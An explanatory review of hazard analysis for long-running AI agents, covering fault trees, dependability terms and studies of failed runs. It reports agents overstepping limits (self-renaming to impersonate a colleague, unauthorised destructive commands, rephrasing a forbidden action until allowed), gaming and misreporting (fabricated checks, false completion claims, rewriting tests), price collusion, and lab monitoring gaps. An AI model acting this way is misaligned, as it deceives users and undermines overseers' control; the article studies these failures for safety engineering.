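# Hazard analysis for long-running autonomous AI agents: fault trees, failure modes and recovery

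## What is hazard analysis, and what is an unattended AI agent?

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering in which people work out, before any accident, how a system could cause a loss and how to prevent that loss or limit the damage. For example, an analyst might list the ways two aircraft could end up flying too close together, then either estimate how likely each one is or change the design to prevent it. The practice developed around weapons, power stations and aircraft. According to IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis*, engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree, one of the best-known tools of hazard analysis, in 1962 to study the launch control system of the Minuteman I missile.

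An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools and reading the results. Some agents now do this for hours or days while nobody watches the individual steps. An early mistake can then remain in the agent's notes, affect later steps and lead to a change in an outside system before a person looks. Engineers have methods for working out how such a chain of events might start and what would stop it, but they developed many of those methods for machines whose parts wear out or jam. It is not obvious how well the methods apply to software that runs exactly as built and still picks the wrong action.

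### The parts of an agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour comes from training on examples, not from rules written by a programmer. On its own, it cannot open a file or send a message. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, provides that ability. It builds the model's input, runs its tools, stores its state and controls when it stops. A tool is any operation the harness will carry out at the model's request, such as a terminal command, a click in a browser or a chat message.

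At each step the harness assembles an input from the instruction, the list of tools and the record so far. The model writes a reply, which may contain a request for a tool. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until a reply marks the task as finished or the run hits a limit on steps, time or money. A run is one execution from instruction to end, and its full record is the trajectory. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trajectory as a repeating cycle. The agent starts from a state $x_t$, which covers both the agent and its surroundings, takes an action $a_t$, observes a result $o_{t+1}$ and arrives at the next state, $x_{t+1}$. The run ends at step $T$.

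The harness also manages the model's memory. Between calls, the model keeps only what the harness puts back into its input, which has a maximum size. On a long run, the harness therefore has to drop or summarise older material, or save notes to files that the model can read later. A note can be stored correctly and still be false. If a summary changes "not checked" to "verified", every later step that reads the summary starts from a false claim.

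### A run that went wrong

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on office work in a simulated software company. It has 175 tasks and internal sites for code, documents, project tracking and chat. The agent's coworkers on the chat are language models, each with a name, a role and a list of responsibilities. The agent gets a browser, a code editor and a terminal. Wang and colleagues reconstructed one run, which used Amazon Nova Pro, from its released log.

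An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then clone it (make a local copy) and start a server. Its chat login had administrator rights. The agent opened the user administration page with its second browser action, and seven actions later it had changed the name and username on its own account to "Alex Turner", so the directory listed two users with that name. It guessed addresses for the repository and a wiki and ran two web searches, but none of these worked. Then it opened a direct message to a different colleague, Mike Chen, addressed the message to "Alex" and asked for the repository. After that, it answered every prompt to continue by saying that it was waiting for Alex Turner, 81 times in all. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had cloned nothing and its account still had the wrong name.

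Xu and colleagues include the same trick in their list of odd mistakes, but they describe the agent as renaming another user, whereas in the log it renamed itself. Nova Pro is an old model, and we can't tell from one run how often current agents do such things. The log is useful because it is public and short enough to read in full.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who build dependable computers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which are near-synonyms in everyday speech. Their usual definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a later failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, qualified this way because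 somebody has to decide where to stop tracing causes back.

Wang and colleagues place the fault in the renamed-account run at the model's decision to rename an account instead of searching the directory for Alex Turner. The resulting errors were that the directory held two Alex Turners and that, after the message to Mike Chen, the agent's record showed Alex Turner as having been asked. The failure came when the run ended with no repository and no server. The chat system still listed the administrator under a colleague's name after the run, and restoring the agent to an earlier saved state would not have reversed this external effect.

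Another analyst could judge differently. The administrator login is a candidate fault, because the run needed administrator rights to open the user administration page. The message to Mike Chen is another candidate, because it would not have reached Alex Turner whatever the accounts were called.

Avižienis and colleagues call an error latent as long as nothing detects it. Many errors stay latent and do no harm, because new data overwrites them or the system never uses the incorrect part of its state. Both errors in this run stayed latent to the end, although the directory page showed the duplicate name and the conversation header showed Mike Chen's name.

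Identifying a failure requires a statement of what the service should have been, and for an agent that statement must include more than a goal. Wang and colleagues write a task specification as $S = (G, I, \mathcal{A}, B)$, where $G$ is a test that the final state must pass, $I$ is a set of conditions that must hold, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions the agent may take, and $B$ is its budget. A run completes its task if $G$ holds at the end. It complies with policy only if, in addition, every action belonged to $\mathcal{A}$ and the conditions in $I$ held wherever they applied. In the example, $G$ requires a cloned repository and a running server, while $\mathcal{A}$ contains no changes to the user directory. The rename was therefore a failure as soon as it happened, and would have been even if the agent had gone on to start the server. The specification can also allow for safe termination,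 in which the agent abstains or hands the problem to a person. A message saying that the agent could not find Alex Turner might have qualified as safe termination.

A component failure is narrower and occurs when a part stops doing what its makers specified, as when a disk breaks or a memory cell becomes corrupted. The log contains no such failure. The browser and the chat server worked, and the model ran as built but chose badly, which is a behavioural failure. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) makes a related point about engineering in general: component failures still cause many losses, but interactions among parts that each work as designed are growing in number and importance.

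### Loss and hazard

A system fails when it does not meet its specification, but safety engineers are ultimately concerned with harm to people and to what they value. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as death, injury, a leak of sensitive information or a failed mission. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions outside the system.

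The definitions of hazard and loss separate what designers can control from what they cannot. Engineers at a nuclear plant cannot control the wind or the location of the nearest town, but they have some control over whether radioactive material is released. The release is therefore the hazard, and the deaths downwind are the loss. A hazard must also be a state that the system never needs to enter. Flight is not a hazard, even though an aircraft in flight can crash, because aircraft need to fly to serve their purpose.

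Suppose the loss to prevent in the simulated company is a leak of confidential information. The hazard is then a directory that links a colleague's name to an account that isn't theirs, and the worst-case surroundings include an employee who looks up Alex Turner and sends a password to the wrong account. The log records no such message, so the run contained the hazard without that loss. The 81 turns of waiting were an obvious failure but posed little hazard unless something urgent depended on the server.

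*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) lists losses and hazards for a generic AI company that uses coding agents on its own software. The six losses include the loss of proprietary information and the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or codebase. One of the eight hazards is that safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the deployed model. Inverting this hazard gives a safety constraint: safeguards must always match or exceed what the model can do.

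The analysis depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) illustrates the choice with a telephone. If the complaint is that the bell is too quiet to hear from a remote part of the house, the system can be little more than the telephone itself; if the complaint is static, it has to include the lines outside. The handbook also sets an inner boundary, the limit of resolution, below which the analyst ignores how the parts work. For an agent, the outer boundary could enclose the model alone, the model and harness, or both together with the accounts they can change and the people whose job is to check. If the system is only the model, the rename is just another well-formed line of output. Carlucci and colleagues draw the boundary around the whole organisation.

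### What makes a run long

Wang and colleagues list seven components of a run's length: loop iterations, tool calls, tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), clock time, changes to outside systems, the number of agents taking part, and sessions. A run can be long by some of these measures and short by others. The renamed-account run took 98 agent actions and 22 minutes but changed outside systems only twice, with the rename and the misdirected message. On Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending business, runs exceed 20 million tokens, though the individual decisions stay simple. RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, instead fixes a budget of clock time, up to eight hours.

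Which measure matters depends on the hazard. Token count matters for memory, because the harness must cut or summarise a record that outgrows the model's input. Clock time matters because other things can change while the agent works, as when a colleague edits the same file. The number of sessions matters because each new session is a handover that loses anything unsaved. The number of changes the agent makes to outside systems matters because somebody may have to undo them.

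Failures also make runs longer. Wang and colleagues distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon of the actual run, and give the example of a twenty-operation task that takes eighty operations because of repeated failures. Most of the renamed-account run was spent waiting. A correlation between failure and run length therefore partly reflects the time and steps that failures add.

Human-equivalent duration is the time a person would take to do the same task. It measures the task's difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Kwa and colleagues, whom Wang and colleagues cite, found that the duration at which agents succeed half the time has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

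### How far people leave agents alone

In ordinary business, AI agents work unattended less than the word "autonomous" suggests. Wang and colleagues, writing in November 2026, cite a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields. Of those systems, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. About a third still ran more than ten steps without intervention. The study counts systems, not the amount of work they do, so a few agents that run for days would barely affect its figures.

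AI developers appear to give their own agents more freedom. Carlucci and colleagues describe a typical frontier laboratory, using public documents and some of their own assumptions, so the description fits no single company exactly. In this laboratory, agents generate code, carry out research and manage infrastructure, and they have write access to the developer's own codebase. Commands outside a permitted list usually need human approval, and people normally review an agent's code before it is merged. Between those checks, automated systems do most of the monitoring, and staff examine only a minority of cases in depth. The researchers worry that a monitoring delay of 30 minutes may be too long, given how fast agents act. At the pace of the renamed-account run, an agent would take about 130 actions in that time. For hazard analysis, an agent can therefore be unattended even if someone will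 read its log that afternoon.

### Reasoning forward and reasoning backward

Leveson and Thomas describe a tank that explodes. Moisture gets in and causes corrosion, the corrosion weakens the metal, the tank ruptures under its operating pressure, and the fragments injure people. An analyst can work forward from the moisture, asking what each event would lead to, or backward from the injury, asking what could have produced it. Engineers call the forward direction inductive and the backward one deductive.

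Backward reasoning finds causes only for the losses that somebody thought to list. An analysis that starts from "the server never ran" leads back to a missing repository address, then to a question that never reached Alex Turner, then to the message to Mike Chen. It may never reach the renamed account, which requires a different starting point, such as "a name in the directory leads to the wrong person". Forward reasoning finds consequences only for the actions on its list. Starting from "the agent edits a user record" reveals the false identity immediately, but somebody has to have listed user records, and an agent with a browser and a terminal can do more things than anyone can list.

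Three established methods of hazard analysis start from different points. In failure mode and effects analysis, which Vesely and colleagues class as inductive, the analyst lists the ways each part or function can fail and traces each failure forward to its effects. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from a single unwanted event and works backward, through AND and OR gates, to the combinations of causes that would produce it. In system-theoretic process analysis, the analyst starts from losses and hazards, models the system as controllers and feedback, and looks for commands that would be dangerous to give, withhold or mistime even when every part is working.

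## How do agents fail on long runs?

By reading records of real runs, an analyst can find failures they would not otherwise have thought of. Most published test results give only the outcome, so several research groups have read complete trajectories to find the step at which each failed run went wrong.

### Decisive errors come early

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work by typing commands in a terminal. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, which grades only the final state of the machine. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each ran in three harnesses. The researchers kept the 89 tasks that all 21 combinations of models and harnesses had attempted, which left 1,794 usable runs, of which 1,184 had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations for each failed run, then two people read the whole trajectory independently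 and settled the labels.

The annotators marked three steps in each failed run:

- The decisive error, $t_{\text{err}}$, is the error that determined the failure. Annotators chose it in hindsight, and it need not be the first mistake in the run.
- Lock-in, $t_{\text{lock}}$, is the point after which the agent never got back on course. It describes what happened in that run and doesn't prove that recovery was impossible.
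- The first visible sign, $t_{\text{obs}}$, is the first output that shows something is wrong.

The median decisive error came at step 7, the median lock-in at about step 12, and the median first sign at about step 16. A typical failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error usually came about a quarter of the way through.

These medians overstate how long agents had to recover. Within a single run, the median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step, and 39% of runs had no gap. However, 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. An early error doesn't necessarily make a run fail, since 71% of the successful runs contained at least one error that the agent later corrected.

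In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository and save it with git, a program that records versions of files. At step 2, the agent ran a command meant to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing and left the agent where it was. As written, it stays in the current folder without an error if the search finds nothing. The agent took the lack of output as a sign of success. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong folder, and it wrote every page of the site there without seeing an error message. At step 23 it tried to add the files to git and got an error saying that the folder was not a repository.

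The sign of the mistake appeared 21 steps later because the agent could save files in the wrong folder without error. The git command was the first action that required the agent to be in the folder it thought it was in.

### Most causes are misused information

Zhao and colleagues also recorded what triggered each decisive error. They call a trigger "epistemic" when the agent had, or could easily have got, the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it.

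| Category | Trigger of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Misused information (57.9%) | Acted on an unchecked assumption (false premise) | 30.7% |
| | Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misread a command's output | 4.4% |
| | Carried on despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| | Acted before making basic checks | 3.7% |
| Lack of competence (32.8%) | Lacked knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
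| | Chose a sound approach but carried it out badly | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | Met an external obstacle | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

An agent can hold on to a false belief despite a good deal of contrary evidence. In one run, a Gemini agent had to create a shared folder at a fixed location. It began its command with sudo, a program that runs other commands with administrator rights, and got an error that sudo could not be found. The program wasn't installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. Its next command created the folder without sudo and then used sudo to add a user group. The shell runs the second half of such a command only if the first half succeeds, so this time the error about sudo meant that the folder now existed. The agent nevertheless wrote that it could not create the folder, built another one in its home directory and confirmed that the permissions on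 that folder were correct. The home directory belonged to the administrator account, so the agent had full rights from the start.

Misused information was the largest category for all 21 combinations of model and harness, with shares from 44% to 80%. Distinguishing misuse from incompetence takes some judgement, because a more capable model might have understood the message about sudo. Still, the annotators agreed well on causes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect).

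The share of failures attributed to the environment is probably too low. Zhao and colleagues planned 5,040 runs, and 1,197 of them crashed or never finished, mainly because of the infrastructure or the harness. They excluded these runs because an incomplete trajectory is weak evidence about the agent's choices, but such failures matter to anyone planning a run of several days. The study's runs were also fairly short, and its models date from 2025.

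### How faults enter a team of agents

Wang and colleagues studied where failures begin in multi-agent systems. Of their 95 failed runs, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of runs in which agent teams answer questions by searching, reading files and writing code. Some of the teams ran on Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file reader, a coder and a terminal agent. The others were built with CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a group of experts for each question.

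For each run, the annotator recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. In the Who&When runs, this fault occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between it and the failing output was 67% of the run's length. The gap is long partly because Wang and colleagues count the final wrong answer, or the end of the run, as the symptom, whereas Zhao and colleagues count the first visible sign.

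People had already labelled a decisive step in every Who&When run, the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. The origin of the failure matched that step in 45% of the 88 runs and came before it in 42% (37 runs). In those 37 runs, a wrong assumption was usually already in the team's plan or list of facts, and the decisive step acted on it. An analyst who stops at the decisive step would miss that assumption.

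The most common fault, at 42%, was a wrong decision made with adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, in which an agent asserted a fact it had never observed or reported a check it had never made. In some of these, the agent filled a tool's input with a placeholder, such as a dummy access key for a map service, and the tool reported success anyway. Misread or dropped observations made up 11%, handoffs between agents 8%, tool interfaces 7%, defective instructions 4% and the environment 1%. In just over half of the runs, then, the agent had the information it needed but made a wrong decision or misread or dropped an observation. The share was similar in the terminal study, though the categories don't match exactly.

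In 74 of the 95 runs, agents kept the wrong belief or plan and used it again. A fabricated fact usually reached the final answer within about five steps, while a misread observation took about eight and a half.

The team's design affected which faults occurred. Fabrications caused 39% of the CaptainAgent failures but only 7% of the Magentic-One failures. A fifth of the CaptainAgent runs failed before any expert began work, because the manager passed on a garbled or different task. The experts could then competently answer the question they received and still fail the original task.

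These figures need more caution than those from the terminal study, because Claude made all the annotations and Wang and colleagues report no human check of them. Language models are often poor at diagnosing failed runs. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the best model, GPT-5.1, was right 18% of the time when given no further help. Wang and colleagues gave their annotator a detailed protocol, and it placed the origin of the fault within one step of the human label in 59% of runs. This gives some support to the finding that faults enter early. The shares for each kind of fault have weaker support, and Wang and colleagues expect a human check to change some of them.

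The sample also contains almost no harm to the outside world. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared or third-party system. This is weak reassurance because the tasks were questions and programming exercises in sandboxes (closed test environments), where the agents had little to damage. The renamed account in the simulated company is closer to what a deployed agent could do.

### When the harness supplies the answer

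Wang and colleagues repeatedly found the same failure in Magentic-One runs. The orchestrator called its model to update the team's progress, but the model provider's content filter rejected the call, which ended the agents' work. The harness then printed a final answer, although no agent had produced one.

A plain text search of all 184 raw records found the crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) and in none of the 126 CaptainAgent runs. In 25 of the 26 crashed runs, the harness supplied the answer. Human annotators blamed the orchestrator in four of those 25 runs and another agent, usually the web surfer, in the other 21. The web surfer may well have made a mistake earlier, but the labels don't show the crash, and a better web surfer would not have stopped the harness from making up an answer.

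For a hazard analysis, the made-up answer is worse than the crash because it looks like a finished job. The owner of a crashed run can see from the error message that something went wrong. Software engineers could fix this fault without changing the model, provided their analysis included the harness. The terminal study excluded crashed runs, which would have removed many such cases before anyone read them.

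### One symptom can have several origins

Both studies depart from an earlier approach that sorts failures by what they look like. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known example, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Its categories were drawn from records of seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks, which six human experts helped to analyse. The current version has 14 failure modes in three groups. The first group covers the system's design and instructions, and includes disobeying the task specification, repeating steps and not recognising when to stop. The second covers how agents work together, and includes failing to ask for clarification and acting against their own stated reasoning. The third covers checking, and includes stopping too early and verifying incorrectly.

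The MAST taxonomy gives engineers a common vocabulary and a starting list for forward analysis, but its labels mostly describe symptoms. Wang and colleagues assigned MAST modes to their own runs, about three per run, and compared them with the origin of each run's fault. In the 44 runs labelled "incorrect verification", the fault had begun as a wrong decision in 16, a fabrication in 16, a corrupted handoff in six, a misread observation in four and a defective brief in two.

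Failures with different origins need different checks. To catch a fabrication, the verifier would have to check the source of each claimed fact. That check would miss a corrupted handoff, because every fact might have a good source and still answer the wrong question. To catch that, the verifier would need the user's original request. A designer who knows only that verification failed might add another verifier with the same information, and it could approve the same mistake.

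One origin can also lead to many symptoms. A wrong choice during planning was among the three most common origins for each of the ten failure modes frequent enough to analyse. Depending on what followed, a bad plan could appear as repetition, early stopping or poor checking.

A taxonomy of failure modes also depends on the systems it was drawn from. In the systems Cemri and colleagues studied, agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines teams in which each agent keeps its own private record and may answer to a different person. Three of Cemri and colleagues' 14 modes, including loss of conversation history, don't arise in these teams, but other failures arise only there because they require separate owners or private information. An analyst should therefore treat any published list of failure modes as incomplete for a new design.

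Bi and colleagues point out that labelling the first mistake in a failed run may not identify the cause of the failure, because capable agents often repair early errors. To get runs with known causes, they took successful runs and inserted faults that made them fail. This gives reliable labels, but only for the faults the researchers thought to insert.

### A vending business that fell apart

The runs in these studies lasted tens of steps. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested much longer runs, with simple work and older models. Each agent started with \$500 and ran a simulated vending machine. It had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and pay a daily fee of \$2, while another agent stocked the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

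Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of \$2,218 in cash and goods, against \$844 for the one person who tried the task. In its worst run, it sold nothing and ended with \$476. Every model had runs that failed, and the failures often began in the same way. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived and asked for the machine to be stocked. The request failed because the goods had not arrived yet, as deliveries could come later in the day. The agent could have waited a few hours, but many agents treated the failed request as a crisis.

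In the shortest Sonnet run, the agent decided to close the business. When it noticed that the daily fee was still leaving its account, it reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. It answered further prompts by insisting that the business no longer existed. The worst run of another model, o3-mini, began with the same mistake about a delivery, but the agent later started describing its tool calls in prose instead of making them, and it made no working call for about 1,300 messages. Both runs began with a false premise, like the wrong folder in the terminal study, but what the agents did after the first contradiction caused more damage.

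Running out of memory does not seem to explain why the agents failed. The harness gave them only the latest 30,000 tokens of the record, so early details dropped out as a run went on. But when Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's memory filled up with the day it stopped selling, the correlation across models was only 0.167. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its memory filled up. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one.

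Full memory therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may contribute. The correlation is based on averages for nine models, and some runs may still have failed because one important message had dropped out of memory.

### Newer models run better businesses

The successor to this test is harder. It lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon Labs, the company behind both versions, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about \$63,000 in that year.

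In a competitive version, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had the highest average balance, \$11,182. Because rivals divide the customers, this figure isn't directly comparable with the \$63,000. The agents also began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Better performance had kept these businesses from collapsing, but it exposed another failure. A score based on money would reward a price agreement that held, even though the owner could face prosecution for price-fixing in a real market.

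*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had one agent run 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, with a shared warehouse and 1,372 products to choose from. Demand followed sales records from real machines. Five recent models had three runs each. All 15 runs made money, but four of the five models did worse than a fixed set of inventory rules that used no language model. The rules finished with about 211,000 yuan and GPT-6.1 Sol with 309,000. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000.

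The recorded faults are ordinary mistakes that the agents repeated. One Kimi K3 agent placed the same order for 21 products six times in about a month, although some of those products weren't selling. It ordered 80 more units of one product when it already had 2,158 unexpired units in the warehouse. A GLM-5.3-Flash agent tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when only three units remained. The system rejected the requests, and the agent sent the three units to one machine. Five days later it made the same four impossible requests and corrected them in the same way.

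Both times, the GLM agent noticed its error and dealt with the immediate problem, but it didn't change the plan that led to the error. Shi and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such faults are. Asset growth slowed between the early and late parts of 13 of the 15 runs, though demand and stock had also changed by then. A business like this can lose money gradually for months without any one event that would alarm its owner.

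### Current coding agents build on their own mistakes

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine recent models on 69 programming tasks. Each task is a chain of 5 to 15 requests, such as writing an interpreter for one version of a language and then upgrading it version by version. The agent has two to four hours for each request and always continues from the code it left behind. Hidden tests grade every request.

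Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, passed 56.8% of its requests but completed only 18.5% of its chains. Failures again came early. Averaged over all models, the share of runs with no failed request was 34.9% in the first fifth of the chain and 9.0% in the last fifth. For every model, this share fell most between the first and second fifths.

Agents passed 70.2% of the requests that followed a success and only 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Part of this gap must come from earlier mistakes causing later failures, because most of the tests recheck earlier features and fail again if an old fault hasn't been repaired. But weak models and hard tasks also produce strings of failures, even when one failure doesn't cause the next. Starting each request from correct code and measuring how much the pass rate improves would separate these effects, but Zeng and colleagues have not yet run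 that experiment.

Few agents failed for lack of time, since only 12% of failed requests came within five minutes of the time limit. Zeng and colleagues classified a sample of 2,157 final reports and found that in 52% of failed requests, the agent called the work complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, the agent listed failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Reports that mentioned no problem were more informative from Opus 5.5 than from most agents, but 26% of the requests with such reports from Opus 5.5 failed the hidden tests.

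The agents often stopped because their own tests passed. If an agent has misread the specification, it will probably write the same misreading into its tests. A Qwen 3.8 Max agent building a mail server wrote a faulty test, then changed correct behaviour to satisfy it, although the official standard was in its workspace. A DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agent with more than three hours left saw a result that contradicted the documentation and accepted it because the inherited code did the same. Runs that passed the same requests were more likely to have used an outside reference, such as the original application or an independent test suite.

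In these cases, agents seem to misuse information they already have, as they did in the terminal study. This still happens even though the models are more than a year newer and a typical agent now fails at much larger jobs. Zeng and colleagues don't count causes, so we can't tell whether the share of failures caused by misused information has changed.

### What developers object to

Benchmarks give an agent a fixed task, while real users have preferences and change their minds. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions that developers had made public between September 2024 and April 2026. A language model searched the sessions for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and a second pass removed claims that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118 episodes. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample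 of these to be genuine.

The most common complaint was that the agent had broken an explicit rule, which happened in 38% of all episodes and 49% of those where the agent worked in a terminal. Some of the terminal agents asked for confirmation after being told not to, and a few ran unauthorised destructive commands. In 27% of episodes the agent misread what the developer wanted, and in 23% it gave a false account of its own work, for example by declaring a task finished too soon. Faulty code appeared in 18% of episodes, and malformed commands or tool calls in 3%. An episode could have more than one label.

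Most episodes (90.5%) wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage. This figure can't be applied directly to unattended agents, because the developers were present, typically sending three to five messages per session, and may have stopped some actions before they did harm. The method also finds only faults that somebody complained about, so it misses any that the developers overlooked or fixed without complaint.

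Episodes became less frequent over the period, but broken rules and false reports made up a growing share of them. Testing only the finished code can miss both.

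## How do behavioural failures differ from component failures?

In most of the failed runs described so far, no component had broken. Reliability engineers developed their methods largely for component failures, and those methods rely on properties of components that agents may not have.

### Parts that wear out

A shutdown valve that has to close within 15 seconds has failed if it takes longer. *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, uses this example to teach the failure categories of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems that depend on electronics and software. Under the standard, a random hardware failure happens at a random time and results from physical degradation, such as wear.

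An engineer with records of thousands of valves can estimate how often they fail, though not when a particular valve will fail. The rate may change while a part is new and again as it wears out. Between those periods, engineers usually assume a constant rate $\lambda$, which gives a part the probability $e^{-\lambda t}$ of surviving to time $t$. At one failure per 100,000 hours, a part has about a 92% chance of lasting a year.

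Rates like this let an analyst calculate the risk for a whole system. If two valves fail independently, and each fails to close one time in a hundred, both fail one time in ten thousand. Repair is also simple, because a technician can fit a new valve of the same design.

### Faults in the design

IEC 61508 also defines systematic failures, which follow deterministically from a cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation. Examples include a programming error and a valve installed backwards. Replacing the valve with an identical one installed in the same direction wouldn't help.

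A systematic failure needs both an existing fault and a condition that triggers it. The fault may go unnoticed for years, but the failure recurs whenever the condition does. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that the condition can arise at random, so the failure may look random to the user. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same time. The program might crash only once a month, even though the mistake is always in the code.

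Software doesn't wear out. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) concludes that all software faults are systematic, so engineers cannot calculate a program's reliability from random failure rates. A second copy of the program doesn't protect against these faults, because it contains the same mistakes.

Safety engineers disagree about whether learned systems have only systematic faults or also random ones. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) reasons that IEC 61508 would classify all their faults as systematic, though the standard doesn't explicitly discuss learned systems. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that AI software itself introduces random dangerous failures, and *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) also treats learned models as subject to random error.

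Both views are partly right about agents. A model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training, normally stay the same from run to run, so a tendency to make a certain mistake is a permanent fault. Whether the agent makes the mistake in a given run depends partly on chance. Human error also depends partly on chance, and the definition in IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* includes errors people make in routine work because of stress, tiredness or lack of attention. The rate of an agent's mistakes can also be measured, but a rate measured on one set of tasks may be wrong for another.

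### A wrong action can be well formed

When a machine part fails, its output often leaves the normal range. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a pump that should deliver 100 to 110 litres a minute. It can fail by delivering nothing, too little, too much or a fluctuating flow, and a flow meter would reveal any of these.

Most agent actions have no such meter. For example, a format check would have passed the renamed account in the simulated company. Catching the mistake would have required knowing what the user had asked for and that Alex Turner was somebody else.

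*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. The technician does the wrong thing even though no single component seems to have failed.

Pan and colleagues therefore want engineers to judge how an agent works as well as what it produces. They count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, and stopping to ask a person as a success if the agent lacks the information to continue. This definition is hard to apply because, as they acknowledge, a model's written reasoning can be made up afterwards, so a checker may approve reasoning that had little to do with the action.

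### The odds depend on wording and history

An agent's chance of failing can depend on how somebody phrased the request. A valve's failure rate also depends on outside conditions, such as heat and vibration, but engineers can usually measure those.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent attempted every task five times with the same instruction, and with random word choice switched off where the model allowed it.

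The results still varied, and agents that solved a task on one attempt often failed it on another. Small rounding differences are one reason. A busy server may group requests differently, which changes the order in which it adds numbers and so how it rounds them. This can change one word of the agent's output, and the agent then builds on the new word.

To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues gave each task a consistency score of $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, and one that succeeds in four attempts out of five gets 0.36. Giving constant failure the top score makes sense because an operator can plan around a task that never works.

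The researchers also made tools fail at random, with a probability of 20%, and most models coped well. Then they rewrote each instruction in five ways that kept its meaning, and many models did worse. Someone who tests an agent as they would a machine would probably test for broken tools but might not think to rephrase requests, because rephrasing hardly looks like a change in operating conditions.

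An agent's earlier output can affect its later behaviour because the agent reads that output as it works. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that correctly rejects a forbidden action, then rephrases it several times until one version no longer seems forbidden. This is an illustration in a position paper and doesn't indicate how often such failures happen, but it shows why an analyst can't treat steps as independent, with the same probability of failure at each.

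### Consistent and scattered errors

If an agent fails a task, would another attempt fail in the same way? Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by splitting a model's errors into bias, the part that stays the same across attempts, and variance, the part that changes:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

"Error-incoherence" is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and it approaches 1 if the mistakes are scattered around the right answer.

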